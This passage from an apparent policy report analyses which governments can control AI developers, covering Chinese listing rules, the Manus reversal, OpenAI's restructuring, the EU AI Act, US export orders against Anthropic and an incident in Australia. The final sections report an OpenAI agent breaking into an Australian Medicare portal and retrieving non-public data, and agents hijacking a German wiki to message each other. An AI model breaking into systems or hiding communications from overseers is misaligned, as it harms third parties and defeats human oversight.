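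The comparison is weakest on physical location. An advanced chip factory takes years to build and needs thousands of trained workers and a network of suppliers nearby. SK hynix could take American money without anyone worrying that its Korean factories would move to the United States. An AI company can copy a trained model's weights to another country in hours, although American export controls could stop it from doing so. If the Netherlands had taken control of an AI developer instead of Nexperia, the owner might have kept a working copy of everything the company had made. The owner would still have lacked the researchers and computers to train the next model, so a government that wants lasting control of a developer would need control over those.

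## Checking whether the state decides where a developer may raise money: China

SMIC left the New York stock market and raised money in Shanghai. China's AI developers can also raise a great deal at home, but they need official permission to sell shares abroad, and in 2026 the government began using that requirement to decide where they are registered. It went further by making Meta give up its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had already moved to Singapore.

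### How foreign money reaches a Chinese company

Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business. Startups in those industries still wanted dollars from American venture funds, so their lawyers devised the variable interest entity (VIE), in which an offshore company controls a Chinese business by contract and not by owning it. It usually works like this:

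1. The founders register a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, and foreign funds buy shares in it.
2. The holding company sets up a subsidiary in mainland China. Because foreigners own the subsidiary, it cannot hold the licences that the business needs.
3. The founders, who are Chinese citizens, own a separate mainland company that holds the licences and runs the business.
4. The subsidiary signs contracts with that company and its founders. The company pays over its profits as service fees. The founders hand over their votes, pledge their shares, and agree to sell the business to the subsidiary if the law ever allows it.
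5. Accounting rules let the holding company report the business's revenue as its own, so it can go public in New York or Hong Kong, where the funds can sell their shares.

A VIE is one kind of red-chip structure, the term for a Chinese business controlled by a company registered abroad. In industries open to foreigners, the overseas company can own the business and needs no contracts to control it. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) traces the VIE to the web portal Sina, which used it to list in America in 2000. Alibaba and Tencent later used the structure too.

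Investors in a VIE own part of a Cayman company whose claim on the Chinese business depends on the contracts. If a founder broke them, the investors would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get around China's limits on foreign ownership. American senators have complained about this risk. Chinese officials complain instead that the profits and the listed company are abroad, beyond their direct authority, while the data and the customers are in China.

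Chinese regulators prefer H shares, which a company registered on the mainland sells in Hong Kong. A lawyer cited in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* said this structure lets the authorities supervise the listed company itself. Foreign shareholders who sell their shares may also come under China's foreign-exchange rules, so officials can see money leaving the country.

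### How a filing becomes a veto

Until 2023, a Chinese business with a Cayman parent could often list abroad without the securities regulator's approval. Rules in force since March 31 of that year treat such a company as Chinese if the mainland supplies at least half of its revenue, profit or assets and its main operations or most of its senior managers are there. A company that meets this test has to file with the regulator within three working days of applying to a foreign exchange, and it can't list until the regulator confirms that the filing is complete.

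The regulator has 20 working days to decide, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more information. It can therefore block a company by continuing to ask questions, without issuing a refusal the company could dispute. The rules also forbid listings that the government considers a threat to national security.

By April 17, 2026, only 28 of 470 filings, or 6 percent, had used a VIE. That share is weak evidence of how often the regulator turns VIEs away, since companies that expect trouble may not apply. The waiting times are better evidence. According to Caixin, companies with VIEs took 475 days to get through the filing process, against 252 and 190 days for companies using other structures. Zhipu was losing about 13 million yuan a day before its IPO. At that rate, waiting 475 days instead of 190 would have added 3.7 billion yuan in losses, nearly as much as the IPO raised.

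ION's figures, which a Chinese law firm compiled from the regulator's data, show companies changing their routes before the pressure peaked:

| Route for listing abroad | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through an offshore company | 55 | 12 |
| Hong Kong, through an offshore company | 31 | 29 |
| Hong Kong, directly by a mainland company | 38 | 102 |

The offshore share of the Hong Kong listings fell from 45 to 22 percent, mostly because many more mainland companies listed directly. MiniMax still got clearance with a Cayman parent before its January 2026 IPO, but conditions then tightened quickly. Only one company with a red-chip structure reportedly got clearance for Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), a law firm analysis.

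The regulator denied in March that it had banned VIEs, and legally it hadn't, but it confirmed that it had asked some companies to take their offshore structures apart before going ahead. For a company that is burning cash, such a request has almost the same practical effect as a ban.

### StepFun and Moonshot come onshore

Dismantling a VIE means cancelling the contracts, moving the foreign investors' shares into the mainland company or buying them out, moving the offshore cash to the mainland, and rewriting the staff share plans. Caixin estimates that this delays an IPO by six to twelve months. The taxes can include 10 percent on money leaving China, possibly another 10 percent on investors' gains, and 20 percent on the founders' income. If the tax on gains applies, a fund that paid $100 million for shares now worth $500 million could owe $40 million for swapping them for mainland shares,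 before it has sold anything.

StepFun, a Shanghai developer that the former Microsoft executive Jiang Daxin started in 2023, moved first. On April 3, 2026, it turned its main Shanghai entity into a joint-stock company, the form a mainland company needs to sell H shares. The change was relatively easy because much of its funding was already Chinese. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) explains that state-linked shareholders need approval to hold investments abroad, so the VIE was inconvenient for them too.

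StepFun then removed the VIE and raised nearly $2.5 billion in May from electronics companies, Hong Kong's government investment company and others. ifeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reported in June that StepFun was about to apply to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of up to $12 billion, and that its 2025 revenue was almost 500 million yuan.

StepFun has not listed yet. On December 4, Reuters reported that StepFun and Infinigence, another AI startup, had paused their Hong Kong plans after an anti-corruption investigation brought down Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, according to the Taiwanese site cnyes' *#階躍星辰 新聞*. Regulators are reviewing technology investments he had supported. StepFun did what the securities regulator wanted, and local state money made that easier, but its connection to the local government has now delayed its IPO.

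Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had more offshore arrangements to undo. It had raised over $2.2 billion offshore from Alibaba, Tencent, the venture firm HongShan and others through a set of special-purpose companies. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, held about 79 percent of the mainland entity, but that share hardly reflected who had funded the business. Each investor's rights to sell, get its money back or buy more shares had to go into a new agreement under Chinese law.

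Moonshot had not announced a decision in late April. By early September it had unwound its overseas holding company and filed confidentially in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. That was under five months later, sooner than Caixin had estimated. Moonshot's legal seat has therefore moved to China from the offshore parent that earlier press reports described.

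Investors kept backing Moonshot despite the delay. Its annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and usage, reached $300 million in June, and in July the company was finishing a funding round that might value it at more than $30 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). By September its valuation was $50 billion. New investors included the state-owned phone company China Mobile, and Moonshot had raised more than $5.5 billion in total, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

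Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, reports that Moonshot has also considered selling shares in Shanghai, because it needs cash and Hong Kong has a long queue of applicants. Shanghai may not be quicker, since the mainland exchanges accepted only six new IPO applications between July and early November, after 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny*. The latest target for the Hong Kong listing is the first quarter of 2027, and Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, puts early talks with investors in October.

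### Manus leaves, and China calls it back

The filing rules apply to companies that want to list, but Manus wanted to be bought and had already moved its headquarters out of China. It makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Manus built the agent largely on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier developer. Its case is still the best evidence of how far China will go to keep an AI company.

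Xiao Hong and his colleagues developed the first version of Manus at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company set up in April 2022. A Singapore company of the same name followed in about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025, and within weeks the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. American critics objected to an American fund backing a Chinese competitor, and US authorities reportedly looked into the deal.

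In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. The company was about three years old, the median age at which the European startups in Weik's data moved. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and more than $100 million of annual recurring revenue. On December 29, 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but neither company confirmed it.

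China's commerce ministry announced a review ten days later. On April 27, 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. It gave no reasons. Withers calls this the first foreign acquisition that China has publicly blocked under these rules, which date from 2021.

How could China forbid an American company to buy a Singaporean one? In an analysis that the legal publisher Chambers carries, a Chinese disputes lawyer reconstructs the argument:

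- China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". Buying an offshore company can therefore count as investing in the Chinese activity behind it.
- The security review rules cover important information technology and key technologies when the foreign investor gains actual control.
- If a review finds a threat to national security, the office can forbid the deal, or order the parties to restore the earlier situation if they have already closed it.
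- Nobody can appeal the decision.

The office's order refers to the "Manus project" and names no company. The lawyer infers that officials treated the Beijing research, the move to Singapore and the sale as one undertaking, and based their jurisdiction on its origin in China. That reading is plausible, but the order is very short, and it remains unclear how much past activity in China is enough to give officials jurisdiction.

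Commentators cited by Withers say that Manus also broke Chinese controls on exporting technology and data, but the security review is the only certain legal basis. Although the commerce ministry listed those controls among the things it would assess, the authorities have never announced that Manus violated them. According to the Chambers analysis, one relevant entry in the export catalogue covers only technology designed for Chinese and minority languages.

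A legal argument alone would not have made Meta comply. China also had the founders within reach. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that two Manus executives had been informally advised, but not formally forbidden, to leave the country. The commerce ministry said it was unaware of this. Several of Manus's early backers were Chinese, and Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024. Outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most.

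Undoing the deal took months. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, and the founders were seeking $1 billion towards buying the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that early investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, planned to pay $2 billion to buy it back. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On August 11, it told users that it was becoming independent again and that some of them might lose data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

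The order can reverse the transfer of shares and user accounts, but Meta's engineers had more than five months to learn how Manus worked, and no order can remove that knowledge. If China mainly wanted to keep the technology from an American rival, it acted too late to succeed completely. The order could still work very well if China wanted to discourage similar sales.

Moving headquarters does little to protect a company whose technology and team came from mainland China. Lawyers had called such moves "Singapore washing", and many saw little point in requesting a security review because the rules set no specific penalty for skipping one. But the government can force companies to undo a deal after it closes, which is reason enough to seek a review first. The Chambers analysis advises buyers to make government approval a condition of closing.

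A founder who leaves China before starting the company might be safer. The Manus order does not settle that case because it rested on work done in Beijing, and China has not published a test that such a founder could use to determine what is allowed.

### Limits on American money from both sides

China responded to Manus with broader limits on who may invest. In April, regulators told several private companies to generally refuse American money unless they had official approval, according to cnyes's summary of a Bloomberg report. Withers says the reports named Moonshot and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

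The United States had already restricted the same investments because it did not want American money to strengthen Chinese technology. A Treasury rule in force since January 2, 2025 covers chips, quantum technology and AI in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. Americans may not invest in a company there that is developing an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and they must report investments in companies whose models take more than 10²³. Lower limits or outright bans apply to some uses, including military ones. The leading Chinese developers' newest models probably exceed the 10²⁵ threshold.

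The US government does not approve deals in advance, so American investors have to judge for themselves whether the rule applies and risk penalties if they are wrong. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law, extended it to more technologies and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations.

The Treasury rule exempts publicly traded shares, so an American fund barred from Moonshot's private rounds could buy its shares once they trade in Hong Kong. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, argues that Washington restricted chips but not capital, so Western banks are now helping to finance a company that the chip controls should have held back. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America are reportedly working on the IPO, which could raise up to $5 billion. Moonshot trained its flagship model on Nvidia chips despite the controls.

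The argument is right about public markets, but it overlooks the limits on private investment. The United States also keeps a separate list of Chinese companies, including SMIC, whose publicly traded shares Americans may not buy. In December 2021 the US government added SenseTime, an AI company known for facial recognition, just before its Hong Kong IPO. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors, and still raised about $740 million that month.

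SenseTime's experience suggests that closing the gap would harm Chinese developers less than Constantin's argument implies. Moonshot seems to be short of chips more than money, since demand for its Kimi K3 model has strained its computing capacity. Restricting chips was therefore probably the more effective choice, even if some chips got through.

### DeepSeek raises money at home on its own terms

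DeepSeek shows how much a Chinese developer can raise without foreign investors. Until June 2026 it relied for funding on High-Flyer, its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. It then took outside money for the first time, in a round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion).

Press reports agree on the outline of the deal but not on every detail, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the internet companies JD.com and NetEase 3 billion each. These commercial investors got no votes or board seats and cannot sell their shares for five years. Liang kept about 84 percent of the shares. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes him as still committed to building AI that matches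 human abilities in general.

The exception was the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested 1 billion yuan, about 2 percent of the round, and kept voting rights. Huxiu describes those rights as covering matters related to computing. Tencent invested ten times as much and received no voting rights.

DeepSeek raised another round of nearly $16 billion in October from large Chinese technology companies and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The round was more than four times the size of Mistral's in September and about a quarter the size of Anthropic's in May.

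### What control costs China

The financial cost looks small so far. Investors valued Moonshot at around 170 times its June recurring revenue, while Anthropic's May valuation was about 30 times its annualized first-half revenue. The comparison is rough, because both companies were growing fast and Moonshot released a much stronger model in July. Still, Moonshot's higher multiple is hard to reconcile with a shortage of capital. Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, counts 381 Chinese unicorns and argues that American pressure is fuelling the boom.

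Valuations don't reflect all the disadvantages of raising money in China. Chinese developers have lost most of their access to American venture funds and nearly all their access to American exchanges, so they depend on Hong Kong, the mainland exchanges and a fairly small group of large Chinese investors. Officials influence all of these at once. The mainland exchanges nearly stopped accepting applications within months, and StepFun's IPO stalled over a political scandal. Developers in the United States can also find the market closed, but they rarely have to worry that one government will cut off every source of funding at once.

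DeepSeek's terms are also a poor guide to what other developers can get. Few founders can put 20 billion yuan into their own company, and investors accept five years without votes or an exit because they want a stake in the country's most famous developer. A country with smaller savings than China's would take a much bigger risk by turning away foreign money, because its developers might not be able to replace it on any terms.

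The effect on talent is harder to measure. The lawyer whose analysis Chambers published sees the Manus order partly as protection for Chinese industry, arguing that teams build products with China's data, cheap engineers and cheap electricity, then sell them to American companies. Blocking such sales keeps successful companies at home, but it also makes starting a company in China less rewarding. Engineers who expect to want an American buyer have a reason to leave before they start a company that officials could call back.

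The choices of the leading developers' founders suggest the opposite. Yang worked at Meta and Google before starting Moonshot in Beijing, and Jiang left Microsoft to start StepFun. Both had good alternatives and chose China. But they chose in 2023, when a founder could still hope to raise dollars through a Cayman company and list in New York, so their decisions don't show what a founder would do under the 2026 rules.

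Chinese founders have kept much of their power over investors. Liang has more control over DeepSeek than most American founders have over their companies, and Moonshot could still choose Hong Kong and Western banks. But founders can no longer sell their company or move its legal seat without the state's permission. In April, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies not to rush to dismantle their offshore structures, since the rules still allow them. Moonshot dismantled its structure anyway, though it had more invested in it than most.

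## Working out which governments can give a developer orders

China based its order to undo the Manus sale on work done in Beijing. Other governments can look for a basis for giving a developer orders in the five layers of hosting, or in access to their markets, which they can use even if they host none of those layers.

### Legal seat: Delaware and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, so in OpenAI's case Kathy Jennings legally represented everyone. When OpenAI proposed in 2024 to remove its for-profit business from the nonprofit's oversight, she opened a review. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, and in October 2025 she agreed not to object to the rest. In return, according to the Delaware Department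 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI made several commitments:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
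- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Jennings got this much partly because OpenAI needed money. SoftBank had said that a $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, so a long court fight would have been expensive.

The commitments specify who makes safety decisions, but not what those people must decide. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The commitments do little to address this criticism, since they require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the for-profit board. The others can sit on both boards, so they would be overruling themselves if the nonprofit rejected a decision by the for-profit board.

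Delaware would not have the same power over other developers. Anthropic also has its legal seat there, but it was never a charity, and the state's attorney general has no comparable right to enforce the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A country that attracts a developer's legal seat gains the powers already in its company law, which usually protect shareholders.

### Headquarters and staff: California

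California also had influence over the restructuring, because its attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets there. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI committed to keeping its headquarters in the state and to giving 21 days' notice before moving them, changing its mission or transferring control. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

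The agreement does not allow California to veto a move. The directors' duties under Delaware law also take precedence over the promise about headquarters, so the board could move the company if it concluded that the mission required it. But 21 days is long enough for the state to ask a judge to intervene.

California also has a general law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very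 little for OpenAI.

SB 53 does not require a developer to be based in California, but having staff there makes the law easier to enforce, because investigators can question people and employees can go to a local official. The federal government can undercut state regulation. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

EU member states have a similar problem. France hosts Mistral, but only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind Mistral trains.

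### Listing: disclosure to investors

A company with shares on an American exchange must publish audited annual accounts. If it is an American company, it must also report every quarter and announce certain major events within four business days. Misleading investors can lead to lawsuits and prosecution. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's computing commitments through such disclosures.

Most disclosure depends on materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A dangerous result in a safety test could be immaterial if it is unlikely to affect profits. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cyber incidents covers attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data. A developer whose agent broke into someone else's computers would normally fall outside that rule, though it might have to disclose the episode if a large lawsuit followed.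 The Commission also cannot order a developer to test a model, change it or hold it back.

Listing rules can still force concessions from foreigners. China long refused to let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. A 2020 American law threatened to end trading in their shares, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. The threat worked because those companies wanted to keep access to American investors, so a country with a small stock market could not expect the same result.

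### Ownership: reviewing who buys the company

Many governments can review a foreign purchase and block it. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, requires buyers to notify the government before taking a large stake in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. In November 2022 ministers used the act to make Nexperia sell at least 86 percent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, more than a year after the purchase. Nexperia sold the factory to an American company.

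If the law had existed in 2014, Britain could have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind or attached conditions, such as keeping the leadership of major projects in London. The law is of little use now because Google did not need to buy more shares to move control of Gemini to California, so there was no purchase to review.

Foreign ownership also gives a second government some power over a developer. If Washington orders Alphabet to keep a model inside the United States, its DeepMind engineers in London have to comply, even if British ministers object.

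### Computing sites: permits and chips

A country can refuse a data centre planning permission or an electricity connection, or set conditions on either. After the Medicare breach, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals. But permits give a government the most leverage before construction. Once a data centre is running, its operator may not know what a customer is computing, and the customer can often rent elsewhere.

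The country that controls the supply of chips has more power over developers. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. This let it set some of the terms on which data centres in the Gulf operate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning this into a system of safety regulation. Governments would let only developers that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Auditors would check how data centres use their chips, for example by sending coded requests to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with a secret training run would respond late. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without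 certification could not import the chips.

The proposal relies on a very concentrated industry. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The proposal also relies on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power at large sites, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many places. American policy moved away from the proposal in one respect in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that required developers to report large training runs.

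### Market access: the EU AI Act

The EU hosts few frontier developers but has about 450 million consumers, and its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test the models and protect them from theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

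These duties began in August 2025, though providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to fix a problem or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

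The maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025, so a fine this year could reach about $390 million, roughly three days of its expected cash burn. Alphabet could owe more than $10 billion on its 2024 revenue. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a European startup with €100 million of revenue could be fined 15 percent of it, a larger share than large American developers could face. Losing the European market would threaten a large developer more than the fine.

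Enforcement also needs people. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

The Commission's first cases involve agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by late July. OpenAI later filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring and that the Commission would not say when it received the report. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies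 as soon as December.

Any penalty could take years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the Commission's enforcement of the EU's law on large online platforms as the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, a few months after the rules began to apply, and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. A developer could release several generations of models in that time.

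### The Brussels effect and its limits

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies often follow EU rules all over the world, although nothing obliges them to do so outside Europe. Her 2020 book on the subject gives five conditions for it:

1. The market is too large for companies to ignore.
2. Its regulators have the skill and authority to enforce the rules.
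3. The rules are stricter than elsewhere, so a company that meets them satisfies most other countries too.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay in Europe, whereas capital can go to another country.
5. A company finds it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate version for Europe.

The fifth condition holds for some parts of an AI developer's work. Training a frontier model costs so much that no developer would train a second one just for Europe. If the Act leads a developer to test a model more thoroughly during training, users in Brazil and Japan benefit as well. But a developer can cheaply change the finished product for European users by switching off features, applying stricter filters, or releasing the model later.

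In 2024 Meta and Apple withheld AI products from the EU, and both blamed uncertainty about its rules. Meta declined to release a model that could process images. Apple, which was objecting to a competition law, held back its new AI features for iPhones. Those features arrived about six months after their American release, so the rules delayed the product without changing what Apple offered elsewhere.

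Europe's power is weakest when a developer keeps its most dangerous model off the European market. In spring 2026 the EU wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI had given the Commission access to one of its new models, but Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that after August it would make sure it got access if needed. That threat is credible against a company that sells other models in Europe, but it is less clear that the Act would let the Commission demand access to a model that nobody offers there.

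### Washington and Anthropic: the government as customer

The United States hosts every layer of Anthropic, so its attempts to control the company show what a government with a full set of powers can do. In the first dispute, which was over a contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

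President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March because the Pentagon had used two laws, and by April the courts had issued opposite preliminary rulings. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies but not with the Pentagon, and that military contractors could use Claude only for work outside their military contracts.

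The final rulings also differed. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation, writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labelling it a danger. On September 25, according to Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, finding that the law left such judgments to the defense secretary. One judge dissented. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October, and the case was still open in November.

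The government therefore succeeded in excluding Anthropic from military work, but it did not get unrestricted use of Claude. Any government can refuse to buy from a developer, even if it hosts no part of the AI industry, but few spend enough for the refusal to hurt the developer. Being based in the United States also gave Anthropic the protection of a constitution and courts that could restrain the government. A founder comparing countries may value that protection as much as cheap capital.

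### Washington and Anthropic: export controls on models

The second intervention was faster and much more powerful. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require one company to get a licence without issuing a public rule. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later.

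Anthropic had no quick way to tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The Commerce Department lifted the requirement on June 30, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

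Lawyers still disagree about whether the order was legal. Export law clearly covers sending controlled technology abroad, or showing it to a foreigner inside the United States. But a person who types a question into Claude receives an answer, not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether the provider has exported anything in that case, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law. An earlier rule, from January 2025, would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are closer to a traditional export. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

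The legal doubt made no difference to users in June, because Anthropic complied at once. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a frontier developer have access only as long as the producing state allows it. Britain or Germany could respond by funding a domestic developer, but one that trains on American chips would still depend on American licences, just as ASML depends on them for some of its machines.

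### One incident, four governments

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a health statistics agency, it found a way to make the server behind a Medicare statistics portal run its instructions, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports, says that a model reached four Australian government systems in all.

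The delay had three parts, according to the documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Dates (Australian time) | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | OpenAI did not record the breach until it reviewed billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| August 12 to September 10 | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia | 29 |
| September 10 to 19 | The agency that runs Medicare knew, or had an unread email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 9 |

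OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. A law requiring prompt reporting would have addressed only the 29-day delay. Shortening the first delay would require a duty to monitor agents while they run, and the last delay was the Australian government's to fix.

The victim and the damaged computer were in Australia, but the Australian government had few ways to compel OpenAI to do anything. Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report such incidents. Its main computer-crime offence requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agent to break in. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) calls the question of responsibility untested. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked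 whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

The EU could have demanded more from OpenAI, even though the victim was in Australia. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from August 12, the report would have been due on August 17, more than three weeks before Australia heard anything. But the breach may have been too minor to count as serious, and the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, which some lawyers think covers incidents like this one. Any report would also have gone to the EU, which has no general duty to pass it on to Australia.

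California could probably not have used SB 53, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An agent that copied some health statistics does not meet that definition. The 2025 agreement is more useful because it entitles the attorney general to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, whether or not any harm has occurred. He could have asked about the agent at the next quarterly meeting if he already knew about it.

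The US government had the most power to act but the least reason to do so. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, but federal prosecutors can subpoena records and question staff. American computer-crime law can cover attacks on machines abroad, though it also depends on intent. The Commerce Department could also have sent OpenAI the kind of letter it sent Anthropic, which might have cut off everyone, including Australians, from OpenAI's models.

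| Government | Its hold on OpenAI | What it could compel | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The victim and the market | Very little in 2026 | No reporting duty for AI developers |
| EU | The market | Documents, model evaluations, interviews, fines | Possible exemption for research; reports go to Brussels |
| California | Headquarters and the 2025 agreement | Meetings and information | SB 53 covers only much graver incidents |
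| United States | Every layer | Records, testimony, limits on access to models | Little incentive to act for a foreign victim |

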